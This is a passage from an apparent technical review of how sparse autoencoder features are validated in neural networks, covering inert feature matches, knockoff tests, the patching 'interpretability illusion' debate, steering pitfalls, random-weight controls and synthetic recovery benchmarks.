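The value-like features were only somewhat more regular. Among those with enough data to analyse, between 14% and 36% had effects limited to a few directions, depending on the SAE. Just 25 of 10,632 had effects in a single consistent direction. Requiring a feature to always promote its own label would therefore reject many features that affect the output.

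### Features that match a known direction but never fire

When researchers know or can estimate the direction that represents a concept, they often look for the SAE feature whose decoder direction is closest to it. They measure closeness by the absolute value of cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical or opposite directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. This comparison doesn't involve the encoder, which determines when a feature fires, so a close match is weaker evidence that the SAE has found the concept than it may seem.

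In the toy network that Bal studied, two properties lay in opposite directions, and a single feature of the well-trained SAE was the closest match to both. The feature fired for only one of them, even though its cosine similarity with the other was 0.9997, ignoring the sign. Bal calls such a match causally inert. A better SAE wouldn't fix this, because it would only learn the properties' shared line more accurately.

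A feature that matches a concept can also have no effect on behaviour because other features have larger activations. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a feature with a suitable direction may repeatedly be left out. This was the main problem in the badly trained SAE.

In that SAE, 17 of the 22 closest matches (77%) never fired, but only about a tenth of the properties had a match at the standard threshold, a cosine of at least 0.90. The paper's abstract overstates the result by presenting the 77% as a share of the matches that pass this threshold. Bal names only one of the 17 as passing it, with a cosine of 0.92. A later run with fixed random seeds gives a better estimate. Of the matches above the threshold, 3 of 18 were inert in the badly trained SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one.

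Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small with 83 concepts. Only 7 had a match with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those matches was inert. The same feature was the closest match for 8 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so the closest match may not show which concept a feature tracks or what effect it has. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often matched features are inert, and each concept direction was estimated from 16 prompts. A simple precaution is to run the SAE on text that contains the concept and check that the matched feature fires.

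### What controlling false discoveries adds

Anyone who tests tens of thousands of features will find some that match a concept by chance. With 32,768 features and a 5% false-positive rate per test, about 1,600 would pass even if none had any connection to the concept.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with a statistical method called knockoffs. The study tested the 512 features with the highest average activation in an SAE for Pythia-70M, using film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The method creates a synthetic copy of each feature's activations. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals do, but contain no information about the labels beyond what the originals provide.

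A classifier then predicts the sentiment from all 1,024 variables. Each feature's statistic is the size of its own weight minus the size of its copy's:

W = |weight of feature| − |weight of copy|

If a feature adds no information about sentiment, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore indicates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method chooses the lowest threshold τ for which

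(1 + number of features with W ≤ −τ) / (number with W ≥ τ) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar selected 129 features with τ = 0.158. At most 11 features could have had a W of −0.158 or lower, since 12/129 is just below 0.1 and 13/129 is just above it.

The method limits the expected share of chance associations in the selected list, here to 10%. This is better than reporting the features with the highest correlations, which gives no such limit. The guarantee assumes that the copies accurately reproduce the features' joint distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, which is a rough fit for activations that are often exactly zero.

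The test doesn't show that a feature is part of the model's computation, because Enkhbayar never edited the model and the labels describe the reviews, not the model's output. A feature could track sentiment perfectly and pass the test even if it had no effect on the later layers.

The paper also concludes that the other 75% of the features carry no relevant signal, which doesn't follow. The method limits false positives among the selected features, but it doesn't limit how many relevant features it misses. It also tests whether a feature adds information beyond all the others. If two features are exact duplicates, neither adds anything, so the method has no basis for selecting either, even if the model relies on both. Researchers who ablate thousands of features also need to control for chance findings, but they have to apply the correction to the measured effects of the ablations.

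### Supervised dictionaries as a standard

A more demanding test selects features by their concept and then checks whether editing them has the right effect. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) applies this test to a task that earlier work had studied closely in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt: the name that appears once, the repeated name, and which of them comes first.

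The first step is to build a dictionary using the correct labels. The feature for "Mary is the answer" is the average activation over prompts with that answer, minus the average over all prompts. Suppose the overall average is (1, 1), the average for Mary is (2, 1), and the average for John is (0, 1). Then Mary's feature is (1, 0) and John's is (−1, 0), so changing the answer from John to Mary means adding (2, 0).

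This supervised dictionary provides a standard for judging an SAE. To score an edit, Makelov and colleagues patch in the activation from a real prompt with the desired name, and check whether the edit produces the same next word as the patch. *Edit accuracy* is the share of edits that do. This is a reasonable target because it compares the edit with what the model does when the attribute really is different.

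The experiment uses two methods to choose which SAE features to edit. The first ignores labels and picks the features that bring the activation closest to the one from the real prompt. The second picks the features with the highest F1 score for the relevant names. In the main comparison, each edit removes one feature and adds another. Only the second method requires the features that track a concept to be the ones that change it.

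The researchers also need to guard against a trivial solution. An SAE could have a separate feature for every combination of names and order, and replacing that feature would change the answer exactly as intended but overwrite everything else. They therefore measure how much of the reconstruction each edit removes and compare it with the supervised dictionary's edits.

Standard SAEs performed much worse than the supervised dictionary. Two newer designs, TopK and gated SAEs, were competitive with it, especially when features were chosen without using their labels. SAEs whose decoder directions stayed fixed at their random starting values did significantly worse, so training had found useful directions. The better results came from SAEs trained on sentences from this task. A standard SAE trained on general text did even worse than one trained on the task.

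The researchers also have to know the right attributes beforehand. Makelov and colleagues took theirs from earlier work on how GPT-2 performs this task, and the sentences follow fixed templates. Success would show that an SAE can recover attributes already known to matter, but it wouldn't validate the thousands of features for which no such standard exists.

### A three-step protocol

The neutrino study does not need a supervised dictionary. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues put each candidate feature through three steps, with separate sets of events for finding features, confirming them and editing them. They fixed the thresholds before each evaluation:

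1. **Association.** The feature must separate events with the concept from events without it, with a score of at least 0.75.
2. **Selectivity.** It must still separate them after the researchers match the two groups on properties that could explain the difference, such as the number of pulses and the total light.
3. **Causal relevance.** Ablating it must raise the direction error by at least 0.05° on events with the concept. The increase must also exceed that from 20 sets of control features by two standard deviations, and so must the difference between its effects on events with and without the concept.

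The feature for bright, clean events passed the first two steps, and its score fell from 0.91 to 0.79 after matching. It failed the third step in all four SAEs that the team trained with different random seeds. Writing its typical values into noisy events didn't change the estimated direction either.

Ablating one feature might not remove a concept spread over many, so the team also removed all 194 features whose strength fell as the share of noise-prone pulses rose. The error again barely changed with three of the four SAEs. It rose by about 10° with the fourth, because the features removed there included one that was important for reconstructing activations in general. Poor reconstruction can't explain the lack of effect, since replacing the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction shifted the estimated direction by only 0.65°.

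They also trained SAEs to preserve the direction head's output, like the end-to-end SAEs of Braun and colleagues. Two were trained only to preserve the output, and neither had a feature for bright, clean events. Two others were also trained to reconstruct the activation. Both had such a feature, but the direction head did not depend on it. This is good evidence that the head makes little use of the concept, even if the activation represents it clearly.

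The team then trained a new network on the same 256 numbers to predict how large the direction head's error would be. Setting the feature for bright, clean events to zero now raised the predicted error by roughly a third. The same happened with all four SAEs. Brightness and noise affect how accurately anyone can reconstruct an event, so they are useful for predicting the error.

Both tests used the same feature, with the same label and specificity, and differed only in the network that used the activation. Anyone making a causal claim about a feature therefore has to specify which output the claim is about. The later layers of a language model serve many tasks, so a feature whose ablation changes nothing on one task may still matter for another.

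## Why a successful edit may not show how the model works

Some features track a concept but have no effect when researchers edit them. Suppose instead that an edit works. The usual argument from the edit to the model's own computation then goes as follows:

1. Editing the feature changes the output as its label predicts.
2. Therefore the feature affects the output.
3. Therefore the unedited model uses the feature to produce that output.

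With good controls, the step from 1 to 2 is sound for edits of the kind tested. The step from 2 to 3 also requires that the edit affect the output through the same pathway that carries the concept on ordinary text. This can be false if the edit activates a normally inactive direction or pushes a feature to a value the model never produces on its own.

### A patch that works by the wrong route

Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example in which the activation has three numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the later layers output h₂ + h₃. On input A the activation is (2, 0, 1), so the output is 1. On input B it is (0, 0, 0), so the output is 0. h₁ differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. Changing h₂ would affect the output, but h₂ is zero on both inputs, so only h₃ normally makes the outputs differ.

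Suppose a researcher thinks the concept lies along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activation on A has a component of (2 + 0)/√2 = √2 along v, and the activation on B has none. Patching from A into B along v therefore adds √2 v = (1, 1, 0), and the output becomes 1, as on input A, even though h₃ is still zero.

| Direction patched from A into B | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ alone | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
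| h₂ alone | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| v, an equal mix of h₁ and h₂ | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| h₃ alone | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

The size of the patch depends on h₁, which differs between the inputs, and its effect comes from h₂, which the model wasn't using.

Ablation has the same problem. Removing the component along v from A leaves (1, −1, 1), which gives an output of 0 because the new −1 in h₂ cancels the signal still present in h₃. A feature that fired in proportion to h₁ + h₂ and had the direction v would be perfectly specific to A. It would also look necessary under ablation and sufficient under patching, even though the model's own signal travels through h₃.

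### The patching illusion in GPT-2

The example is based on a result in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), who call the effect an interpretability illusion. They call h₁ *disconnected* and h₂ *dormant*, and they expected to find such pairs in a language model's MLP layers, which contain its neurons. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, but its outgoing weights turn their activations into only 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity therefore have no effect on anything later.

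They tested this on the task from the previous section, in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with whichever of two names appeared only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads, which move information between tokens, signal in layers 7 and 8 whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output, so it can bypass the MLP in layer 8.

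Makelov and colleagues searched that MLP anyway with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the answer. They also searched the residual stream just after layer 8, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

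| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching one direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the preference, but patching all of the MLP's neurons slightly increased the preference. Most of the direction's effect also depended on its disconnected part, which has no effect by itself. The residual-stream direction had neither problem.

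Another possible interpretation is that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out for any given layer, but they think it unlikely. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger. Random weights contain no learned signal, so this is strong evidence that geometry alone can produce such directions. Makelov and colleagues expect to find one in almost any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

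Researchers found the same pattern in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, when they used patching to change its answers to factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The pattern may also explain an earlier finding that editing a layer's weights can change a fact even when that layer doesn't seem to store it.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their strongest point is that a test that removes the disconnected part can also reject good directions. Natural activations usually vary partly along directions that later weights map to zero, so an accurate description of that variation will include those directions. In the three-number example, A and B differ by (2, 0, 1), and most of that difference is in h₁.

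Wu and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The signal travels through h₃, but the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the full direction raises the output from 1 to 5. With the remainder alone, they get only 1.8, a fifth of the full increase.

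That calculation leaves the remainder at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one before patching. Rescaling restores the output to 5, so the correct direction passes, contrary to Wu and colleagues' claim that rescaling would make it look even worse. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes. The output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), so both directions have the same remainder after rescaling. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, compared with 20% for the correct one. Either way, the test can't distinguish the correct direction from the misleading one in this network, which supports the broader objection.

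Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't use the toy network to settle what counts as faithful, because a different choice of coordinates reverses the roles of the two directions. Their case for GPT-2 is stronger because it also includes evidence from the whole-layer patch and the random weights. But it assumes that MLP layers and attention heads are meaningful parts whose activations an explanation shouldn't freely mix.

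Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP patch changed the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a component still matters if patching it removes half of the preference. The criticism of the factual experiment is more serious, because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and may have learned only to produce one particular answer.

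Despite the dispute, the two groups largely agree about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching changed the answer as intended in about 4% of cases in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They too concluded that the MLP carries almost no information about the names' positions. Yet a patch in the MLP removed nearly half of the model's preference, so a partial change in scores is weak evidence that the model uses the patched direction.

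### Why sparse autoencoders are partly protected

DAS selects a direction for its effect on the output, which makes it more likely to use dormant directions. An ordinary SAE selects directions that rebuild activations, and including a number that is always zero doesn't help with that. In the three-number example, every activation lies along (2, 0, 1), so a single feature trained on A and B would point that way. Ablating it on A moves the activation towards (0, 0, 0), and the output falls because h₃ falls. A feature along v could rebuild (2, 0, 1) only as (1, 1, 0), leaving three fifths of the activation's squared length as error.

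This exact illusion should therefore be less common among SAE features than among directions found by DAS. Lamsiyah and colleagues offer their example as an illustration and don't claim that every trained SAE has the problem. The illusion can still occur, however, because h₂ may be inactive on one task but active in other text, and the SAE may then learn to include it. It also becomes more likely if researchers train the SAE on the model's output, or search thousands of features for the one whose edit has the largest effect.

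### Values the model never produces

An edit can also mislead when its direction is right but it pushes the feature beyond its normal range. Suppose a feature's strength s ranges from 0 to 10 on real text, and a later neuron computes max(0, s − 50). The neuron never fires on real text. If a researcher clamps the feature at 100, ten times its maximum, the neuron fires at 50 and may change the output, which it never does on real text.

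Large edits also tend to weaken everything else in the activation, because language models typically rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer uses it. If the original activation has length 50 and the edit adds a perpendicular vector of length 500, rescaling shrinks the original content about tenfold. Some of the effect of strong steering may come from suppressing the original content. According to *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, steering tends to degrade a model's performance, often considerably, and many studies either don't measure this or underestimate it.

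The Golden Gate Bridge steering still shows that later layers can respond to the feature's direction in a way that fits its label. But many directions can produce the same behaviour. The blog post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* describes hundreds of mutually perpendicular vectors that each make the small model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat write code. The model's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so these vectors span a large part of the space. Successfully steering with one of them doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction for code.

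### One vector with four effects

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shows how much a direction's effect can depend on its length. Under the linear representation hypothesis, directions in activation space correspond to concepts. In a common version, adding two directions combines their concepts, and lengthening a direction intensifies its concept.

In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to learn a single vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v to the activation steers the model towards one task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and each of the other strengths steers it towards a different task. Each strength works only for its own task, so increasing the strength replaces one behaviour with another.

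In the second experiment, Hewitt learned two vectors, v₁ and v₂, that each steer the model well for one task. Their sum, v₁ + v₂, steers it for a third task unrelated to either.

An SAE represents an activation as a sum of scaled directions, but nothing in its training requires later layers to process it that way. The experiments show that later layers can respond to the same direction in entirely different ways at different strengths. Clamping a feature at ten times its maximum is therefore an unreliable guide to its effect at normal strength, and testing two features separately doesn't establish what they do together.

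However, Hewitt's vectors didn't come from an SAE, and gradient descent selected them for this behaviour. They prove that such directions exist, but don't show how common they are among SAE features. Hewitt anticipates the objection that the vectors are unnatural, but sees no reason to think SAE directions are more natural. Vectors learned by gradient descent also steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it formally.

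One could call an edit natural if it produces an activation similar to those found on real text. Edits that set SAE features to ordinary strengths might often meet this standard, and Hewitt's experiments don't test whether the features' effects change with strength. The gradient experiments by Guo, Li and Chen suggest that small edits have predictable effects but large ones often don't. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly.

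It is unclear how closely steering vectors and SAE features are related. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, reasoned that if a steering vector encodes a concept, splitting it into SAE features should recover the feature for that concept. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, the matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. The vectors may work in some way other than by encoding the concepts, the SAE may not represent the concepts the way the model does, or the SAE may split steering vectors badly because it was trained on whole activations. Until researchers know which explanation is right, results about one kind of direction may not apply to the other.

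### Checking the parts, the values and the route

The simplest check is to edit the parts of a direction separately. In the three-number example, this exposes the problem because changing h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output. In a real model, it is harder to know which parts to separate. The outgoing weights of an MLP show exactly which directions of neuron activity have no effect. But in GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8, Makelov and colleagues found no direction that left every later component unaffected. There, they called a direction "disconnected" if it didn't affect the three heads mainly responsible for copying the name.

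They still recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, because it is a bottleneck. Everything earlier layers contribute at a token has to pass through it, so the natural signal can't bypass the site of the edit.

A researcher can avoid the problems of extreme steering by trying several strengths between zero and the observed maximum. If the effect shifts from one behaviour to another as the strength changes, as with Hewitt's vector, a single label doesn't describe what the feature does.

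Even an edit whose strength comes from a real input can produce an unnatural activation. The patch along v used such a strength, but it set h₂ to 1, which never happens on A or B. So it helps to compare the whole edited activation, and what the next components compute from it, with what occurs on unedited inputs. Makelov and colleagues measured the MLP's output along the direction that most affects the copying heads. Before the patch, this output differed only slightly between sentences with the two name orders, but afterwards the difference was large and had the opposite sign.

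The best evidence comes from following the signal through intermediate steps. Makelov and colleagues confirmed that the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the residual-stream direction found by DAS. They also calculated which direction has the greatest effect on where the copying heads attend. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was about 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They could not have identified the source of the signal or the components that use it from a change in the final answer alone. They relied on earlier work that had traced the computation, and no such work exists for most features.

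### What the weights allow a feature to do

Editing activations doesn't change a model's weights, so the weights can show which routes existed before the edit. In the toy network, the incoming weights are (1, 0, 1) and the outgoing weights are (0, 2, 1). The first activation can't affect the output, the second receives nothing from the input, and only the third is connected to both. We have to check each activation separately because the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, taken as a whole, has both incoming and outgoing connections.

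*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) applies this idea to SAE features in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. Comparing a feature's encoder weights with the model's token embeddings shows which input tokens tend to activate the feature. Comparing its decoder direction with the model's output weights shows which next tokens it promotes.

Researchers also compare a feature's decoder direction with the weights of the next layer's attention heads. An attention head computes a query for each token, matches it against the keys of that token and earlier ones, and copies more information from the tokens that match better. A feature can affect what a token attends to by changing its query, or how much attention later tokens give it by changing its key. Such a feature may be important even if it doesn't promote any recognisable group of words.

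Liu and Deng then tested these predictions by ablation. For the output tokens, they used 100 features per layer whose promoted tokens formed a coherent group. They ablated each feature on the text that activated it most, and compared the result with ablating another feature of matched size at the same position. Ablating the selected feature changed the score of its main token more than ablating the other feature did in 88–100% of pairs. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other features.

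The predictions about attention also held up. Ablating features that were important for queries, judging by the weights, had a median effect on attention 43 to 2,161 times as large as ablating matched features. For keys, the effect was 9 to 37 times as large.

This is better evidence about the model's own computation than steering alone. Liu and Deng used the weights to predict a specific connection, then tested it with ablations at strengths that occurred on real text. Typical effects are probably smaller, because they ablated each feature where it fires most strongly. In the two Gemma-2 models they studied, only about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of tokens. The analysis covers direct effects on the output and on the next layer's attention, so it misses effects that pass through MLP layers or appear only in later layers.

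The calculations also approximate the model by normalising each feature's direction separately, whereas the model normalises the whole activation. The ablations test a feature's downstream effects, but not the prediction about which tokens activate it.

Examining a neuron's outputs can also correct a description based only on when it fires. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

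## Whether the autoencoder has learned something other than the network

Tracing a signal through a network's weights can show that a feature connects to the right inputs and outputs, but the feature still comes from an SAE. An SAE is a second network with its own training, so its features may reflect what it learned about text more than what the language model does with text.

Training does not reward an SAE for matching what later layers do, and activations carry patterns from the text as well as from the network's computation (see the first section). Text is itself sparse in a way people recognise, since any given word or topic is absent from most passages. An SAE could therefore find sparse, easily described features whether or not the network uses them in its computation.

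*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find "features of the activations" instead of "features of the model". A comment on the post gives an example. Suppose the activations lie along a complicated curve in a plane, and the next layer only rotates the plane. The layer treats every point alike, so the curve plays no part in its computation, but an SAE would still divide the curve into features. So would a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates a layer from input to output through sparse features, because both the layer's input and its output contain the curve.

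### The 2023 answer

Bricken and colleagues argued in 2023 that downstream effects play no part in training the features, so if those effects make sense, that "must be a property of the model".

Towards Monosemanticity tested many features by giving Claude a description based only on when a feature fires and asking whether a given token was among those the feature most promotes. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

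The check is less independent than it sounds, because training fits a feature's direction to the activations on which the feature fires. Suppose a feature fires at strength 1 on some set S of tokens, and no other feature fires there. The direction that minimises the squared error is

d = (average activation on S) − b

In a one-layer model, the output scores depend almost linearly on the activation, so the direct effect of d on a token's score is roughly the average amount by which the model already raises that score on S. If S is Arabic text, the model is already predicting Arabic letters there, so d will promote Arabic letters. The same is true for any S, including one that groups things the model handles separately. When other features fire too, d fits the average of the part of the activation they don't account for, which weakens this relationship but doesn't remove it.

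If a feature has the causal effect we would expect from its interpretation, later layers are not ignoring the pattern the SAE found. Ablation showed that later layers did ignore the neutrino model's feature for bright, clean events. But even when the effect fits, the SAE may have grouped two things that later layers use separately, as it did with the "yellow" feature.

As a control, Bricken and colleagues also shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Shuffling keeps the same weights but destroys whatever the model has learned. Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the team couldn't make sense of them. From reading the features, without scoring them, they concluded that training gives a model's activations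 a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar control with automated scores. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

| Version | What differs from the trained model |
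|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Initial | The weights are those from before any training |
| Re-randomised | Random numbers replace all weights, with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | As above, but the weights that turn tokens into vectors and back are the trained ones |
| Noise control | The weights are the trained ones, but each token gets a new random vector every time it appears |

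In the noise control, a word has no consistent representation for a feature to track. The other random versions still give every occurrence of a word the same starting vector.

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on several layers of each version and sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature, then used it to predict whether the feature fires on marked tokens. Features from the random networks scored close to those from the trained one in many settings, while the noise control scored near chance. The random networks did relatively poorly at the smallest model sizes, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Their reconstruction measures were also generally closer to the trained network's than to the noise control's.

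Training the SAEs on more data didn't change the pattern. Another test used an SAE with far fewer features, only four of them active per token. It reconstructed activations much less accurately but got similar interpretability scores. So the average score can fail to distinguish a poor dictionary from a good one, as well as an untrained network from a trained one.

A short calculation shows how sparse structure can survive random weights. Let z be a list of text properties, most of them zero, and let the columns of D be their directions, so that the activation is x = Dz. A layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces

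Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying x by W changes only the directions of the properties, not the properties themselves or their strengths, even if W is random. Training an SAE on Wx is therefore the same kind of problem as training one on x, although W may make the directions harder to tell apart.

Real layers also include nonlinearities, and Heap and colleagues found signs that random nonlinear layers can also *add* sparse structure. They passed random Gaussian vectors, which contain no sparse features, through a small untrained network. SAEs could reconstruct the network's outputs with sparser codes than they needed for its inputs. Heap and colleagues don't know which of the two effects matters more in the random Pythia models.

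### Single-token features

In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter responds to the result by pointing out that SAEs trained on random networks still have features that fire on a single token, and that these are the easiest for a language model to describe. Another attributes the result to the evaluation methods and expects features from random networks to be of much lower quality.

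Heap and colleagues' own data support this explanation. Their published samples from random networks include features that fire on "trainers", "papers", "small" and "tasks". They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. The entropy is zero if all of the activation falls on "small", and log₂ 8 = 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight tokens.

In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. Features of random networks also scored worse when their activation was spread more widely. Only the trained model had a group of features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

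The commenters are probably right that the experiment reveals a flaw in the score more than in the features. A feature that fires on every "small" really is specific, but an SAE can find it in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues agree, and say they aren't claiming that SAEs capture nothing extra from trained models. But the average score still isn't good evidence, because trained models also have many single-token features, and a high average may come largely from them.

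The same explanation fits an earlier study, cited by Heap and colleagues, in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure from trained chess models much better than from random ones. In language, a word is both rare and meaningful, so sparsity helps an SAE find meaningful features even in an untrained network. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the same way.

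Random networks can't provide a direct test of the 2023 answer. An untrained network predicts text very badly with or without an edit, so an edit can't produce matching behaviour.

### Recovering known features

Researchers can also test SAEs on made-up activations whose true features they know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in only 100 dimensions to serve as the true features, and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct average number of active ones, and counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some SAE direction was above 0.8.

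They tested TopK and three other designs. BatchTopK fixes the total number of active features for a whole batch instead of for each activation, so some activations get more features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct activations using only the first part of the dictionary, which encourages them to put general features there.

| Design | Recovered when all features are equally common | Recovered when frequencies vary widely |
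|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three designs that recovered almost nothing in the first test still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. In the second test, all four designs explained about 71%. A researcher who saw only the reconstruction error would have no reason to suspect that most of the true features were missing.

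An SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the true features. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given vector. Subtracting its contribution removes 0.35², or about 12%, of the vector's squared length. Doing this 20 times, each time on what remains, would leave less than a tenth of the original squared length, even if none of the directions were true features. An ordinary SAE can't do as well because it chooses all its features in one pass, but a large dictionary still gives it many ways to rebuild an activation from the wrong features.

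The percentages in the second test are low partly because Korznikov and colleagues counted features rather than firings. They drew the features' frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 1 in 300,000 activations to 1 in 16. With that distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. The SAEs recovered mostly the common features, so the percentages would be higher if each feature were weighted by how often it fires. Someone looking for a rare feature, such as one for a dangerous kind of request, would still probably not find it.

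An earlier abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* said that SAEs in general recover only 9% of true features and "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The current version limits the first claim to three of the four designs. It replaces the second with a claim the evidence supports better, that current metrics can't confirm that a decomposition is meaningful.

Unlike these features, real ones are probably not independent. *SynthSAEBench* includes correlated and hierarchical features. Its standard SAEs have only 4,096 features for 16,384 true ones, because SAEs for real language models probably also have fewer features than the models do. The best design detected when true features were active with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Linear probes given the correct labels reached 0.97, so a simple classifier could detect most of what the SAEs missed.

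One design in that test, the matching pursuit SAE, picks features one at a time and subtracts each contribution before choosing the next, as in the calculation above. It had the best reconstruction but recovered features poorly. When the same number of features shared fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved but its recovery got worse. Bricken and colleagues preferred a simple encoder because a stronger one might find structure that the model can't use. These results give another reason, since a stronger encoder can exploit accidental overlaps between directions.

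Matryoshka SAEs did best at recovery in the *SynthSAEBench* experiments, but when Korznikov and colleagues tried their own four SAEs on the same synthetic data, Matryoshka did worst and TopK did best. The two studies measured recovery differently, and the *SynthSAEBench* experiments didn't include ordinary TopK. Still, a reversal this large suggests that the details of training matter as much as the design.

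### Checking the benchmarks against known features

Synthetic data can also show whether standard benchmark scores go up when an SAE recovers more true features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the *SynthSAEBench* data and compared their benchmark scores with how closely their directions matched the true ones. Chanin describes the audit as complementary to the results of Korznikov and colleagues.

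Sparse probing, which tests how well a few features can predict a concept, tracked recovery reasonably well. On its most realistic tasks, the rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on how many features the probe used. But probing stops being informative before recovery is complete. With 16 features, almost every trained SAE could detect a single true feature with more than 99% accuracy, although their average cosine similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

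Two benchmarks based on ablation did much worse. One, spurious correlation removal, starts with a probe trained on examples in which two attributes always occur together, such as a profession and a gender. It then ablates the features most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. The score's correlation with recovery was 0.65 with ten features ablated but −0.64 with 500, so at 500 better dictionaries tended to score lower. Even with ten ablated, a perfect dictionary built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

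The other, targeted probe perturbation, ablates features that matter to a probe for one class and checks whether probes for related classes are unaffected. At the standard setting, its scores had almost no correlation with recovery. On SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, scores on both benchmarks fell during training when 500 features were ablated, as if training made the SAEs worse.

These failures show that a benchmark can involve an intervention and still give little evidence about whether the features are right. Both benchmarks measure an ablation's effect on a probe, so ablation could still be a good test of a language model's own behaviour. Chanin couldn't check interpretability scores or causal editing of a model's answers in this way, because the synthetic data has no text and there is no model to produce answers.

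### Dictionaries with frozen parts

For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that could learn only some of their parts. They used three such baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The features' directions stay at their random starting values. Training can change only when and how strongly each feature fires, plus a constant.
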